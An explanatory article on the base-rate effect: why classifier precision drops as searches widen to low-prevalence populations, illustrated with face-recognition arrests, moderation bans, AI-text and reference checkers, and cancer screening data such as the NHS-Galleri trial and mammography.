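# Why AI classifiers lose precision when they search wider populations

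## What do precision, prevalence and search pool mean?

A classifier is a program that sorts items into those that deserve attention and those that do not. Banks run classifiers on payments, online platforms on posts, and police forces on faces. When a classifier picks out an item, it raises a flag, and a person or another program then acts on it. How often the flags are right depends partly on how good the classifier is, but also on the search pool, meaning the people, messages or transactions it checks.

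Suppose an agency scans a million people to find 100 of them. Its classifier flags 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That makes 90 correct flags and 9,999 wrong ones, because the other group contains 999,900 people. Only about 0.9% of the 10,089 people flagged are ones the agency wants to find, even though the classifier has performed to specification.

### Four outcomes, and the rates built from them

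Each decision in the example has one of four outcomes. "Positive" means only that the classifier raised a flag, and "true" or "false" means that its decision was right or wrong.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
| Non-cases | 9,999 false positives | 989,901 true negatives | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

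Four rates come out of this table. Doctors worked with them long before software engineers did, and under different names.

| Term | What it measures | Medical name | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, or base rate | share of the search pool that are true cases | prevalence | 0.01% |
| Recall | share of true cases that get flagged | sensitivity | 90% |
| False-positive rate | share of non-cases that get flagged | one minus specificity | 1% |
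| Precision | share of flags that are correct | positive predictive value | 0.9% |

Recall uses only the true-case row of the first table, and the false-positive rate uses only the non-case row. Precision uses the "Flag" column, which combines both rows, so it depends on how many people are in each row, and therefore on prevalence. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* stresses that prevalence belongs to the population taking a test, not to the test itself, and gives a prenatal example. One combined screen for chromosomal abnormalities has a precision of 2% among 20-year-old mothers, where about 1 pregnancy in 1,000 is affected, and 34% among 42-year-olds, where 1 in 38 is affected.

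Most classifiers give each item a score and flag those that score above a threshold (doctors often say "cutoff") set by the operator. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also flags more non-cases, so a recall or false-positive rate applies only to the threshold at which it was measured.

### The formula for precision

The arithmetic of the example works for any pool:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate]

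The numerator is the share of the pool that the classifier flags correctly, and the denominator is the total share it flags. For the agency, the numerator is 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009 and the denominator is 0.00009 + (0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.010089. Dividing them gives 0.0089, or about 0.9%, as before.

The same relation is easier to use in odds. Odds compare true cases with non-cases directly, so a prevalence of 100 in a million is odds of 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. The likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false-positive rate, and a flag multiplies the odds by exactly that factor:

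odds after a flag = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The agency's classifier has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90. A flag therefore raises a person's odds from 1:9,999 to 90:9,999, or roughly 1:111. Those odds correspond to a probability of 1 ÷ 112, which is again about 0.9%.

The flag multiplies the odds that a person has the disease by 90. *KI-gestützte EKG-Diagnostik* (Haverkamp, Hindricks and Strodthoff, 2026), a German review of AI readings of electrocardiograms, repeats the usual clinical grading, in which a likelihood ratio above 10 counts as strong evidence of disease. A ratio of 90 is well above that threshold. If a patient's symptoms already put the odds at 1 to 4, the flag would raise the probability of disease to about 96%, but if the odds start at 1 to 9,999, the flag is still almost certainly wrong.

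The same formula also gives the likelihood ratio a classifier needs to reach a chosen precision. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) works this out for the tools that US courts use to judge whether a defendant awaiting trial is dangerous. For a flag to be right at least half the time, the likelihood ratio must be at least as large as the odds against a true case, which are 99 to 1 at a prevalence of 1%. Re-arrest for a violent felony before trial has a prevalence of 2–5% in most US jurisdictions, and at 3% the required ratio is about 32. Pollanen puts current tools at roughly 2 to 6, which means that about 6–16% of their "high risk" flags would be right at that prevalence. Rescaling the scores cannot bring the tools up to the required ratio, because any rescaling that keeps people in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each cut unchanged.

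The agency would need a likelihood ratio of 9,999 for half its flags to be correct. With recall still at 90%, that means wrongly flagging only one in every 11,110 non-cases, compared with one in 100 now.

When true cases are this rare, nearly all the possible improvement in precision comes from lowering the false-positive rate. Perfect recall would raise the agency's precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while halving the false-positive rate would almost double it. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports measurements from detectors of AI-generated images. At 1% prevalence, one detector used alone would have a precision of 57% and an ensemble of several only 13%, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times higher.

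### Why "99% accurate" says so little

Accuracy, strictly, is the share of all decisions that are right. The agency's classifier gets 989,991 of its million decisions right, so a vendor could truthfully sell it as 99% accurate, although more than 99% of its flags are wrong. Nearly all of its right decisions are decisions not to flag people the agency isn't looking for. A program that flagged nobody would miss everyone the agency is looking for, yet it would be 99.99% accurate.

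Sometimes the phrase means that recall is 99% and the false-positive rate is 1%. That is more informative, but it still doesn't determine precision. Such a classifier has 99% precision in a pool where half the people are true cases, and about 1% in the agency's pool. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the example of a blood test for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test detects every case and clears 99% of healthy people, but someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease.

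A percentage attached to an individual flag is easy to misread in the same way. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), on the mathematics of detecting AI-written text, describes an instructor who sees an essay labelled "98% AI-generated". To treat that number as the probability that a machine wrote the essay, the instructor would first have to know what prevalence the detector's makers assumed when they calibrated it. The paper also describes a hypothetical detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human ones. Among 10,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, it raises 95 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, a precision of about 16%. If half the essays are AI-written, its precision is 95%.

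### The base-rate fallacy

Judging a flag by the classifier's error rates while ignoring prevalence is the base-rate fallacy. Professionals make this mistake too. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 US primary-care practitioners how likely a person with a positive test result was to have a disease, given a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The median answer was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%.

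That question supplied the prevalence, and most respondents did not use it. When the survey instead described ordinary patients and left respondents to estimate the prevalence themselves, their estimates were far too high. For a 45-year-old woman with no risk factors, the median guess at her chance of breast cancer was 5% before any test, against 0.2–0.3% in the medical literature, and 50% after a positive mammogram, against 3–9%. Morgan and colleagues attribute most of the overestimation to these high initial guesses. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 doctors in Istanbul, found the same pattern, with a median initial guess of 10% for breast cancer. Ignoring the base rate and greatly overestimating it both make a flag look more trustworthy than it is.

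Precision is easier to work out from counts than from percentages. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) presents one problem in both forms. The task is to find the chance that a person with fresh needle marks is addicted to heroin. In percentages, 0.01% of a population is addicted, and 100% of addicts and 0.19% of everyone else have needle marks. In counts, 10 people in 100,000 are addicted, and all 10 have needle marks, as do 190 of the other 99,990. The counts make it easier to see that the answer is 10 out of 200, or 5%. A meta-analysis cited in the paper found that about 4% of people solve such problems in percentages and about 24% in counts. The gain is larger in some groups, such as the medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, who went from 7% to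 45%.

Still, three quarters of people fail even with counts. Weber and colleagues found that many of them converted the counts back into percentages, apparently because they had learned to calculate that way at school, and then got confused. Psychologists disagree about why counts help. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews the two main accounts. One is that the mind handles tallies of events more naturally than probabilities, and the other is that counts make it clear which group is part of which. Fenwick and colleagues think people can learn to solve these problems in either format, since training and diagrams also improve performance with percentages.

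There is some evidence that a skewed AI system worsens people's neglect of base rates. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing an AI's advice. One version of the AI was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. With the skewed version, participants were worse at judging when to rely on the advice, and the AI's bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. With 46 participants, this is suggestive at best, but classifiers are commonly trained in a similar way, on collections rich in true cases, and then used where true cases are scarce.

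### What a wrong flag costs

Low precision matters less when false alarms do little harm. Most fire alarms are false, as Scientific American points out, and people put up with them because a false one only means waiting outside for a few minutes. At the agency's precision, there are 111 wrong flags for every right one. That may be acceptable if each flag leads to a second look at a file, but it is a more serious problem if the flag itself triggers an arrest, a ban or an operation.

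One wrong face-recognition match can lead to an arrest. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after a match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent about six months in custody over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited, though part of that time went on resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. Her complaint says that she lost her home and car, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).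 CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, but precision can't be calculated from that count without the number of searches and correct matches.

People who are wrongly flagged can also lose their accounts and the income they earn from them. Camille Hanson and her husband teach English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta marked the accounts for deletion for fraud and then rejected her appeal, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese article on New York Times reporting. Users can often appeal only to another AI system, according to Constantin's *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026). Meta replied that its newer AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10%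 more violations, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. These percentages compare AI with human reviewers and don't give the share of bans that are wrong.

Doctors have measured that share directly, since surgeons can check what they remove. *Ovarian cancer screening and mortality in the UK Collaborative Trial* (Jacobs, Menon and colleagues, 2016) reports on about 50,000 women who were offered a yearly ultrasound scan. Screening found 164 cancers. But 1,634 women also had surgery because of screening that found only benign growths or normal tissue, about ten for every cancer found. Of these women, 57 had complications from the operation.

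## Why does a wider pool lower precision, and by how much?

People usually search first where they expect to find true cases. A doctor tests patients with symptoms before patients without them, and a bank first checks the account that another bank has complained about. Each widening of the search pool therefore adds people among whom true cases are less common, so precision falls even if the classifier doesn't change.

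Police searches show how steep the drop can be. In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) studied roughly 300,000 stops that New York officers made in 2011 and 2012 on suspicion that someone was carrying a weapon. For each stop, they estimated the chance of finding a weapon, using only what the officer could have known beforehand. The 6% of stops with the highest estimated chances would have recovered half of the weapons, which were mostly knives. Recovering 90% of the weapons would have taken 58% of the stops, so the remaining 42% yielded only 10%. A stop in the top 6% was therefore about 35 times as likely to turn up a weapon as a stop in the bottom 42%.

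Searchers don't always start with the most likely people and work down, though. If they do, searching fewer people should raise the share of searches that succeed. Abrams and Goonetilleke (2025), in *Stop and Frisk Around the Country*, looked for this effect in large US cities between 2019 and 2023, when police frisked far fewer people. The share of frisks that found a gun rose in almost every city, although more people probably carried guns by the end of the period, which would have raised the share anyway. The share that found contraband of any kind, mostly drugs, barely changed in many cities. Abrams and Goonetilleke think this is because US law allows a frisk only on suspicion that someone is armed, so officers find drugs more or less by chance. Widening a search lowers prevalence only if the searcher had some information about where the true cases were and used it.

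### From 10,000 people to a million

Suppose the agency from the previous section runs its classifier, which has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, on 10,000 people referred to it, 5% of whom are true cases. It then runs the classifier at the same threshold on 990,000 other people, 0.05% of whom are true cases.

| | Referred group | Added group | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
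| True cases | 500 | 495 | 995 |
| Correct flags | 450 | 446 | 896 |
| Wrong flags | 95 | 9,895 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 83% | 4% | 8% |

Widening the pool roughly doubles the number of cases found but raises the number of wrong flags about a hundredfold. The 4% in the middle column is the marginal precision, which counts only flags from the newly added part of the pool. The 8% is the pooled precision, which counts all flags.

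The agency does have a reason to widen its search, because half of all the true cases are in the added group and a search confined to referrals would miss them. At a fixed threshold, adding people can never reduce the number of true cases found. An agency that reports only that number will therefore see each widening as an improvement, however many wrong flags come with it.

Pooled precision makes the widening look better than it is, because it includes the referred group's 450 correct flags, which the agency would have had anyway. Across the whole pool, there are about 11 wrong flags for each correct one. The widening itself adds 446 correct flags and 9,895 wrong ones, or about 22 wrong flags for each correct one.

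The gap between the two figures can be much larger when true cases are common in the first group. In *Identification of effective screening strategies for cardiovascular disease prevention*, Selvarajah, Haniff and colleagues (2013) examined a Malaysian government plan to screen all adults for risk of heart disease and stroke. They used a national survey of 24,270 people aged 30 to 74, and counted someone as high-risk if a standard score put their chance of such an illness within ten years at 20% or more. They then lowered the minimum screening age in steps and calculated how many people a programme would have to screen to find one high-risk person.

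The first two columns of numbers below are theirs. The last two show the precision the agency's classifier would have at those prevalences if it looked for high-risk people and its error rates were the same at every age.

| Ages screened | People screened per find, whole pool | People screened per find, newly added ages | Pooled precision | Marginal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–74 | 1.9 | – | 99% | – |
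| 45–74 | 2.2 | 10 | 99% | 91% |
| 40–74 | 2.6 | 41 | 98% | 69% |
| 35–74 | 3.2 | 310 | 98% | 23% |
| 30–74 | 3.7 | 7,169 | 97% | 1% |

Pooled precision falls only from 99% to 97%, even though about 99 flags in 100 would be wrong in the youngest group. Average cost is misleading in the same way. Screening everyone costs about $60 per high-risk person found, but Selvarajah and colleagues put the cost of each extra find from the last widening at about $115,000. That figure is uncertain because a survey of this size would include fewer than 4,000 people in their early thirties, so it probably rests on one or two high-risk individuals. Still, the cost per find clearly rises as screening extends to younger people, since it already takes 310 screenings to find one high-risk person aged 35 to 39.

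### One detector on three pools

Those precision figures come from arithmetic. Measuring the same drop in a working system is harder, because it requires knowing which flags were wrong in every pool. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, were able to do this with a detector meant to pick out moments when economic news moved US share prices. They ran it on the price of a futures contract that tracks 500 large American companies, and it flagged a date if the price moved sharply in the two minutes after the usual announcement time. US authorities publish the dates of their announcements, so Huang and colleagues could check whether each flag matched a real announcement.

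The detector was run on three sets of dates. The first was the Federal Reserve's calendar of interest-rate meetings, where every date has an announcement. The second was the first Friday of each month, when the jobs figures usually appear. The third and largest was business days 6 to 16 of every month, which usually include one release of inflation figures and many days without one.

| Pool | Dates | Prevalence | Flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags wrong |
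|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest-rate meetings | 140 | 1.00 | 126 | 0 | 0% |
| First Fridays | 200 | 0.82 | 122 | 11 | 9% |
| Business days 6–16 | 1,569 | 0.10 | 596 | 487 | 82% |

The detector's precision in the third pool was 0.183. Its average precision in the first two was 0.955, which would also be the expected value in the third if precision were a fixed property of the detector. Across all three pools combined, 59% of flags were wrong, which doesn't match the rate in any one of them.

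The interest-rate meetings could not be used to test for false alarms because that pool contained no non-cases. A detector that flagged every date would also have had perfect precision there.

Prevalence accounts for most of the difference in precision between the pools. When Huang and colleagues put the third pool's own prevalence into the precision formula, it gave 0.177, close to the measured 0.183. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they also used the recall measured in that pool, so only the false-positive rate came from outside it. But that rate was fairly steady. The detector wrongly flagged 31% of the first Fridays without an announcement (11 of 36) and about 35% of the empty days in the third pool, compared with the 36% they had derived mathematically.

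The 36% false-positive rate is very high, and it came from a bug. The detector compared a two-minute price movement with the normal variation over one second, so ordinary drift often looked like a shock. In a simulation with a prevalence of 2%, the faulty detector had a precision of 5%, while a correctly scaled one had 88%. The 82% in the table therefore reflects both a poor detector and a sparse pool, and a better detector would have lost far less precision. The study also covers only one financial instrument and one family of detectors, which apply simple thresholds to price movements and use no machine learning. Huang and colleagues say that the mechanism is general but that the magnitudes are specific to their study.

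### Apple Watch blood-pressure alerts

A consumer product with tens of millions of users shows a milder version of the effect. Some Apple Watches analyse blood flow at the wrist over 30 days and alert the wearer to possible high blood pressure (hypertension). Apple (2025) tested the feature on 1,863 people with no diagnosis, 585 of whom had hypertension. The watch alerted 241 of those 585, a recall of 41.2%. It also alerted 99 of the other 1,278, a false-positive rate of 7.7%. About 71% of the alerts in the trial were therefore correct.

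In February 2026, the medical journal JAMA published an analysis by Jordana Cohen and colleagues of what would happen if every eligible American adult used the feature. They combined the error rates from Apple's trial with the prevalence of undiagnosed hypertension from a national health survey. Precision across the whole eligible population came to 69.1% (HealthDay, *Apple Watch May Not Identify All Individuals With Undiagnosed Hypertension*, 2026), almost the same as in the trial.

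That average again covers very different groups, which *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) separates by age. Among people under 30, 14% have undiagnosed hypertension, and someone who gets an alert has a 47% chance of having it (95% confidence interval 39% to 56%). Among people aged 60 and over, prevalence is 45%, and the chance after an alert is 81% (76% to 86%).

These figures come from a calculation that assumes fixed error rates, and nobody has measured them by following up real alerts. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability*, from the senior author's university, says the team still plans to estimate how many people would get a wrong alert. It puts the number of US Apple Watch users at about 30 million, though not all of them have a suitable model or are eligible. The error rates are also not quite fixed. Apple found that recall and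 the false-positive rate were both lower in people under 60, and these differences push precision in opposite directions.

Wrong alerts here are fairly harmless, though they may cause some needless worry. Of the 99 wrong alerts in Apple's trial, 53 went to people whose blood pressure was raised but just short of hypertension, and who might well benefit from knowing. Apple asks anyone who gets an alert to take readings at home for a week and then talk to a doctor.

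### When does widening pay?

Whether a widening is worthwhile depends on what the finds are worth, what the scanning costs and how much harm the wrong flags do. A simple model adds these up for an average person in the group that the operator is thinking of adding. Widening pays when

prevalence × recall × value of a find > cost of scanning + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate × harm of a wrong flag

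The left side is the expected gain from scanning one more person, and the right side is the expected loss. The prevalence must be the added group's, because the rest of the pool gets scanned either way.

In the example of the million people, suppose each correct flag is worth $10,000 and each wrong flag does $100 of harm. For each person in the added group, the expected gain is 0.0005 × 0.9 × $10,000, or $4.50, and the expected harm is 0.9995 × 0.01 × $100, or about $1. That leaves a net gain of about $3.50 per person before the cost of the search, so widening the pool loses money if an employee has to review each file at a cost of $5, but is worthwhile if software does it for one cent.

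If a wrong flag does $1,000 of harm, for example by freezing someone's bank account, the expected harm per person rises to about $10. That is more than twice the gain, so even free scanning would not make up for it. With free scanning, adding this group makes sense only if the value of one find exceeds the harm from 22 wrong flags, the ratio derived earlier from marginal precision.

Cheaper scanning changes only one term in the inequality. It doesn't reduce the harm to people who are wrongly flagged, so an operator who doesn't bear that harm will widen the pool too far. The table shows how rare true cases could become before each kind of operator stopped widening, assuming that finding a true case is worth $10,000 and a wrong flag does $100 of harm. The percentage is the precision in the last group worth adding.

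| | Scanning costs $5 a person | Scanning costs one cent a person |
|---|---|---|
| Operator counts the harm | 1 in 1,500 (5.7%) | 1 in 8,900 (1.0%) |
| Operator ignores the harm | 1 in 1,800 (4.8%) | 1 in 900,000 (0.01%) |

When scanning is expensive, the careless operator stops at nearly the same point as the careful one, so the people outside the pool are protected by accident. When scanning costs one cent, that protection is gone, and the careless operator goes on to scan groups where only one flag in 10,000 is right.

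Scanning with language models is quickly getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance drops by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. If that continued, a $5 scan would cost one cent within three to four years.

Some searches that used to need a skilled investigator are already cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied how well AI agents can identify who is behind a pseudonymous online account. The agent cost $1 to $4 per profile and did in minutes what could take a person hours. The models relied on the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, so the researchers think the change is more in cost than in any ability beyond a human's. The AI company Anthropic made a similar point about surveillance in a February 2026 statement on its dispute with the US Department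 of War, warning that AI can assemble scattered personal data "automatically and at massive scale". Lermen, Swanson and colleagues also note that a correct match gets harder to find as the number of candidates grows, and that most guesses will be wrong when few of the accounts have a match at all.

Checking references in academic papers is a less alarming case. Few conferences would pay someone to look up every reference in every submission, but a language model can do it for very little. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for such checkers, calculates their precision if 2% of references were fabricated. GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, would have a precision of 4%, so 24 of every 25 references it flagged would be genuine. Its flag roughly doubles the odds that a reference is fake, but those odds start at only 1 to 49. Two DeepSeek models catch at least 89% of fabricated references, but their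 precision would be under 3% because they also flag so many genuine ones. At a prevalence of 1–2%, even the best tool tested would wrongly flag four or five references for each fabricated one it caught.

The real prevalence may be lower than that. *HALLMARK* cites a count that found invented references in 53 of 4,841 papers, about 1%, at one large AI conference in 2025. A paper with one invented reference normally has many real ones, so the share of references that are invented is probably even lower. Running the checker can still be sensible if an editor needs only a minute to look up each flagged reference.

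Criminals face the same calculation, and they usually bear the losses from their own false positives. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats a scammer as someone running a classifier on potential victims. The first email costs little to send, but every reply leads to a long correspondence, and most people who reply will never hand over any money. An absurd story about West African riches puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer wastes less effort. In Herley's model, if 1% of people would fall for an attack, attacking everyone is profitable only when a success brings in more than 99 times what a failure costs. Spammers are the exception because they lose almost nothing on a person who ignores the message, so they have no reason to leave anyone out, and everyone else puts up with the nuisance.

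Regulators can unintentionally push an operator to act more like the spammer. Banks must report suspicious transactions and face fines if they fail to report money laundering. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts uses a formal model to show that excessive fines make banks report transactions they find less suspicious, until the authorities get less information from more reports. In the terms used here, the fine adds to the value of a find for the bank, while investigators and innocent customers bear most of the burden of the extra wrong flags. If a bank is penalized for missed cases but faces no matching penalty for false alarms, its best policy is to report almost anything.

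The model omits several factors. AI can also improve error rates or make it cheaper to check a flag before anyone acts on it, and either would lower the right-hand side even if the cost of scanning stayed the same. Harm may also depend on where the wrong flags fall, because a hundred spread over a city are different from a hundred in one neighbourhood. The value of a find may also change as the pool widens. If the true cases in a low-risk group are milder, or would never have caused trouble, finding each one is worth less, and widening stops being worthwhile sooner than it would under the formula's fixed value.

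## What does cancer screening show about testing people at low risk?

Screening means testing people who have no symptoms, so true cases are rare in the search pool. Researchers have measured the results best in cancer screening. A programme invites a defined group, such as women aged 50 to 69, so the size of the pool is known. A scan or a biopsy (a tissue sample examined under a microscope) then shows whether a flag was right. Cancer registries record later diagnoses among people who tested negative, so researchers can also count missed cases. Randomised trials decide by chance who gets the test, which lets researchers measure whether testing helps people.

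Routine monitoring is also thorough. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* found 20 quality measures for breast screening across 11 guidelines. All 11 guidelines track the share of women called back for more tests (radiologists call this the "recall rate", which is not the same thing as recall), and seven track precision. But only five of the 20 measures had support beyond expert opinion in any guideline.

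### The NHS-Galleri trial

Galleri, a blood test made by the US company GRAIL, screens for more than 50 types of cancer. Tumours shed fragments of DNA into the blood, and a machine-learning classifier checks those fragments for chemical marks typical of cancer. The test also predicts where in the body the tumour started.

The NHS-Galleri trial, which GRAIL funded, tried the test in England's National Health Service. Researchers took blood from 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 once a year for up to three years. The laboratory tested the samples from a randomly chosen half of these people and stored the rest. GRAIL announced the results in May 2026, and the full papers followed in September. The table uses counts from *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026). Prevalence here means the share of people diagnosed with cancer within the follow-up window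 of about a year.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 70,325 | 64,498 | 62,323 | 197,146 |
| Prevalence | 1.60% | 1.49% | 1.54% | 1.55% |
| Correct flags | 419 | 261 | 257 | 937 |
| Wrong flags | 303 | 257 | 304 | 864 |
| Recall | 37.2% | 27.1% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| False-positive rate | 0.44% | 0.40% | 0.50% | 0.45% |
| Precision | 58.0% | 50.4% | 45.8% | 52.0% |

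A precision of 52% is high for a screening test, and is due to the very low false-positive rate. Recall is much weaker, since the test missed 2,114 of the 3,051 cancers. An earlier, far smaller American study of Galleri had a precision of 38%, with 35 cancers among 92 positive results, according to *The Terminator*.

Some of the false alarms may have been early detections of real cancers. Of the 303 people with a false alarm in the first round, 54 were diagnosed with cancer during the next two rounds. At the prevalence in the table, one would expect about nine diagnoses in a group of that size, or somewhat more if the group was older than average. The test had correctly predicted the cancer's location in 44 of the 54. Counting all 54 as correct would raise first-round precision from 58% to 66%, so even in medicine, precision depends on how long someone waits before calling a result a false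 alarm.

### Why later rounds find fewer cases

The first round found cancer in 0.60% of the people tested, and the next two in about 0.40%. A first test can find more cases because undetected cancers have accumulated before it. If a cancer is detectable for an average of two years before it causes symptoms, the first test can find about two years' worth of cases, but a test twelve months later can find only those that have become detectable since the first, plus any that the first one missed.

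Prevalence in the table, the share of people diagnosed with cancer each year, hardly changes. The small drop between the first and third rounds would by itself have lowered precision by only about one percentage point. The fall in recall had a much larger effect, and would by itself have lowered precision from 58% to 50%. Neal and colleagues suggest that the cancers left for later rounds may be less advanced or of types that are harder to detect, because the first round had already removed many of the cancers that the test was good at finding.

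A study with a single round therefore overstates what a yearly programme would deliver. Likewise, results from a classifier's first run on years of accumulated records overstate how it will perform on each day's new ones.

### The same test in a younger group

Suppose a health service used Galleri to test 100,000 people from a group in which only 0.1% are diagnosed with cancer within a year, roughly the rate for people in their early thirties. If recall and the false-positive rate stayed at the trial's overall values, the test would produce about 31 correct flags and 450 wrong ones, a precision of about 6%. Finding one cancer would take more than 3,200 tests, compared with 210 in the trial.

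The trial's results give reason to doubt that its error rates would hold for people at lower risk. The false-positive rate was 0.76% among people in their seventies but only 0.18% among those in their fifties. Detection rates differed by nearly the same factor, so precision was about 50% in both groups even though cancer was much rarer in the younger one. This is the spectrum effect, in which error rates change because the new pool contains different kinds of people. With a false-positive rate of 0.18%, precision at 0.1% prevalence would be about 15% instead of 6%. Nobody knows what the false-positive rate would be at age 30, and Neal and colleagues say the biological source of the false signals is uncertain.

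Whether 6% is too low depends on who is being tested. In England, 6% of urgent referrals for suspected cancer also end in a cancer diagnosis. Doctors accept that many false alarms because these patients already have worrying symptoms that need an explanation. The same odds are harder to justify for a healthy 32-year-old who would otherwise have had no tests.

### Did finding the cancers help?

The trial did not achieve its main goal of reducing the number of people diagnosed with late-stage cancer (stage III or IV) across 12 types that cause most cancer deaths. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, report 706 such people in the tested group and 688 in the control group, a ratio of 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14). When planning the trial, the researchers had expected a reduction of about 20%.

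In the tested group, 342 people had stage IV cancer, the most advanced kind, compared with 397 in the control group. The ratio was 0.86 (confidence interval 0.74 to 1.00). GRAIL (2026) called this result "nominally statistically significant" because the upper limit is 0.998 before rounding. But under the trial's rules, formal testing stopped once the main goal failed, and Sasieni and colleagues say readers should not use these intervals to test hypotheses. The fall in stage IV was also smaller than the rise in stage III.

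GRAIL's explanation is that the test caught some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have been found at stage IV, and found others whose equivalents in the control group will be diagnosed later. This is plausible, and the difference in stage IV cancers did grow from round to round, but only longer follow-up can show whether it is right. The trial was also too small to measure an effect on deaths.

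Experts interpret these results differently. The editorial published with the trial gave an "unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test was ready for population-wide screening (quoted in Levin-Scherz, *Grail multicancer early detection test*, 2026). Two days after the papers appeared, GRAIL announced that an advisory panel to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had voted 10–0 that Galleri is safe, 6–4 that it is effective, and 7–2 with one abstention that its benefits outweigh its risks. According to the announcement, in Disabled World's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026), the FDA doesn't have to follow the panel's advice. Some members who voted in favour admitted that key evidence was missing, according to Vohnoutka's *FDA Panel Narrowly Backs Multi-Cancer Blood Test Despite Doubts It Works*.

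### Mammograms and ten years of false alarms

Mammography, the X-ray screening of breasts, has a much longer record and much lower precision. In the United States, radiologists call back about 12% of women after a digital mammogram, and 4.4% of those women have cancer, according to *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*.

The precision of mammography rises with the age of the women screened. The figures below are for American women having their first mammogram in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Equipment and practice have changed since then.

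| Age | Precision of a first mammogram |
|---|---|
| 30–39 | 3% |
| 40–49 | 4% |
| 50–59 | 9% |
| 60–69 | 17% |
| 70 and over | 19% |

Recent Canadian data also show a higher positive predictive value in older women. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Positive predictive value* gives three possible reasons: cancer is more common in older women, they have had more previous mammograms, and their breast tissue is less dense and so easier to read. The first is a difference in prevalence, while the other two lower the false-positive rate, so a younger pool has both lower prevalence and a higher false-positive rate. *False-Positive and False-Negative Rates of Digital Mammography Screening*, which used US data from 2003 to 2011, found the most false positives among women in their forties, at about 121 per 1,000 women screened.

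In most Canadian provinces and territories, later mammograms also have higher precision than first ones, the opposite of what happened with Galleri. In 2019, precision ranged from 3.8% to 9.9% for first screens and from 4.8% to 16.8% for later ones. The Partnership says this is because radiologists can compare a new image with the old one, so they are less likely to mistake a harmless feature for a tumour. In *Subsequent mammography reduces recall and increases breast cancer detection*, an audit of 19,377 mammograms, radiologists flagged 12% of first mammograms and 8% of later ones. Age may explain some of that gap, because most of the women having a first mammogram were in their forties and most of the others were older.

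Even so, false alarms add up for a woman who keeps attending screening. The US figures in this table come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the European figure comes from *Risk of breast cancer after false‐positive results in mammographic screening*. Tomosynthesis is a newer type of mammogram that creates a three-dimensional image.

| Programme | Women with at least one false alarm |
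|---|---|
| US, yearly for 10 years, digital mammography | 56% |
| US, yearly for 10 years, tomosynthesis | 50% |
| US, every two years for 10 years, digital mammography | 38% |
| US, every two years for 10 years, tomosynthesis | 36% |
| Europe, ten screens two years apart | 20% |

If each yearly screen wrongly flagged a new random 11.5% of women, about 70% would have a false alarm within ten years. The real figure is lower, probably because later screens produce fewer false alarms and because some women have several. The European figure covers about twice as many years but is lower still, mainly because European programmes call back only about 3–7% of women at each screen. Galleri's false-positive rate is so low that ten independent yearly tests would wrongly flag only about 4% of people.

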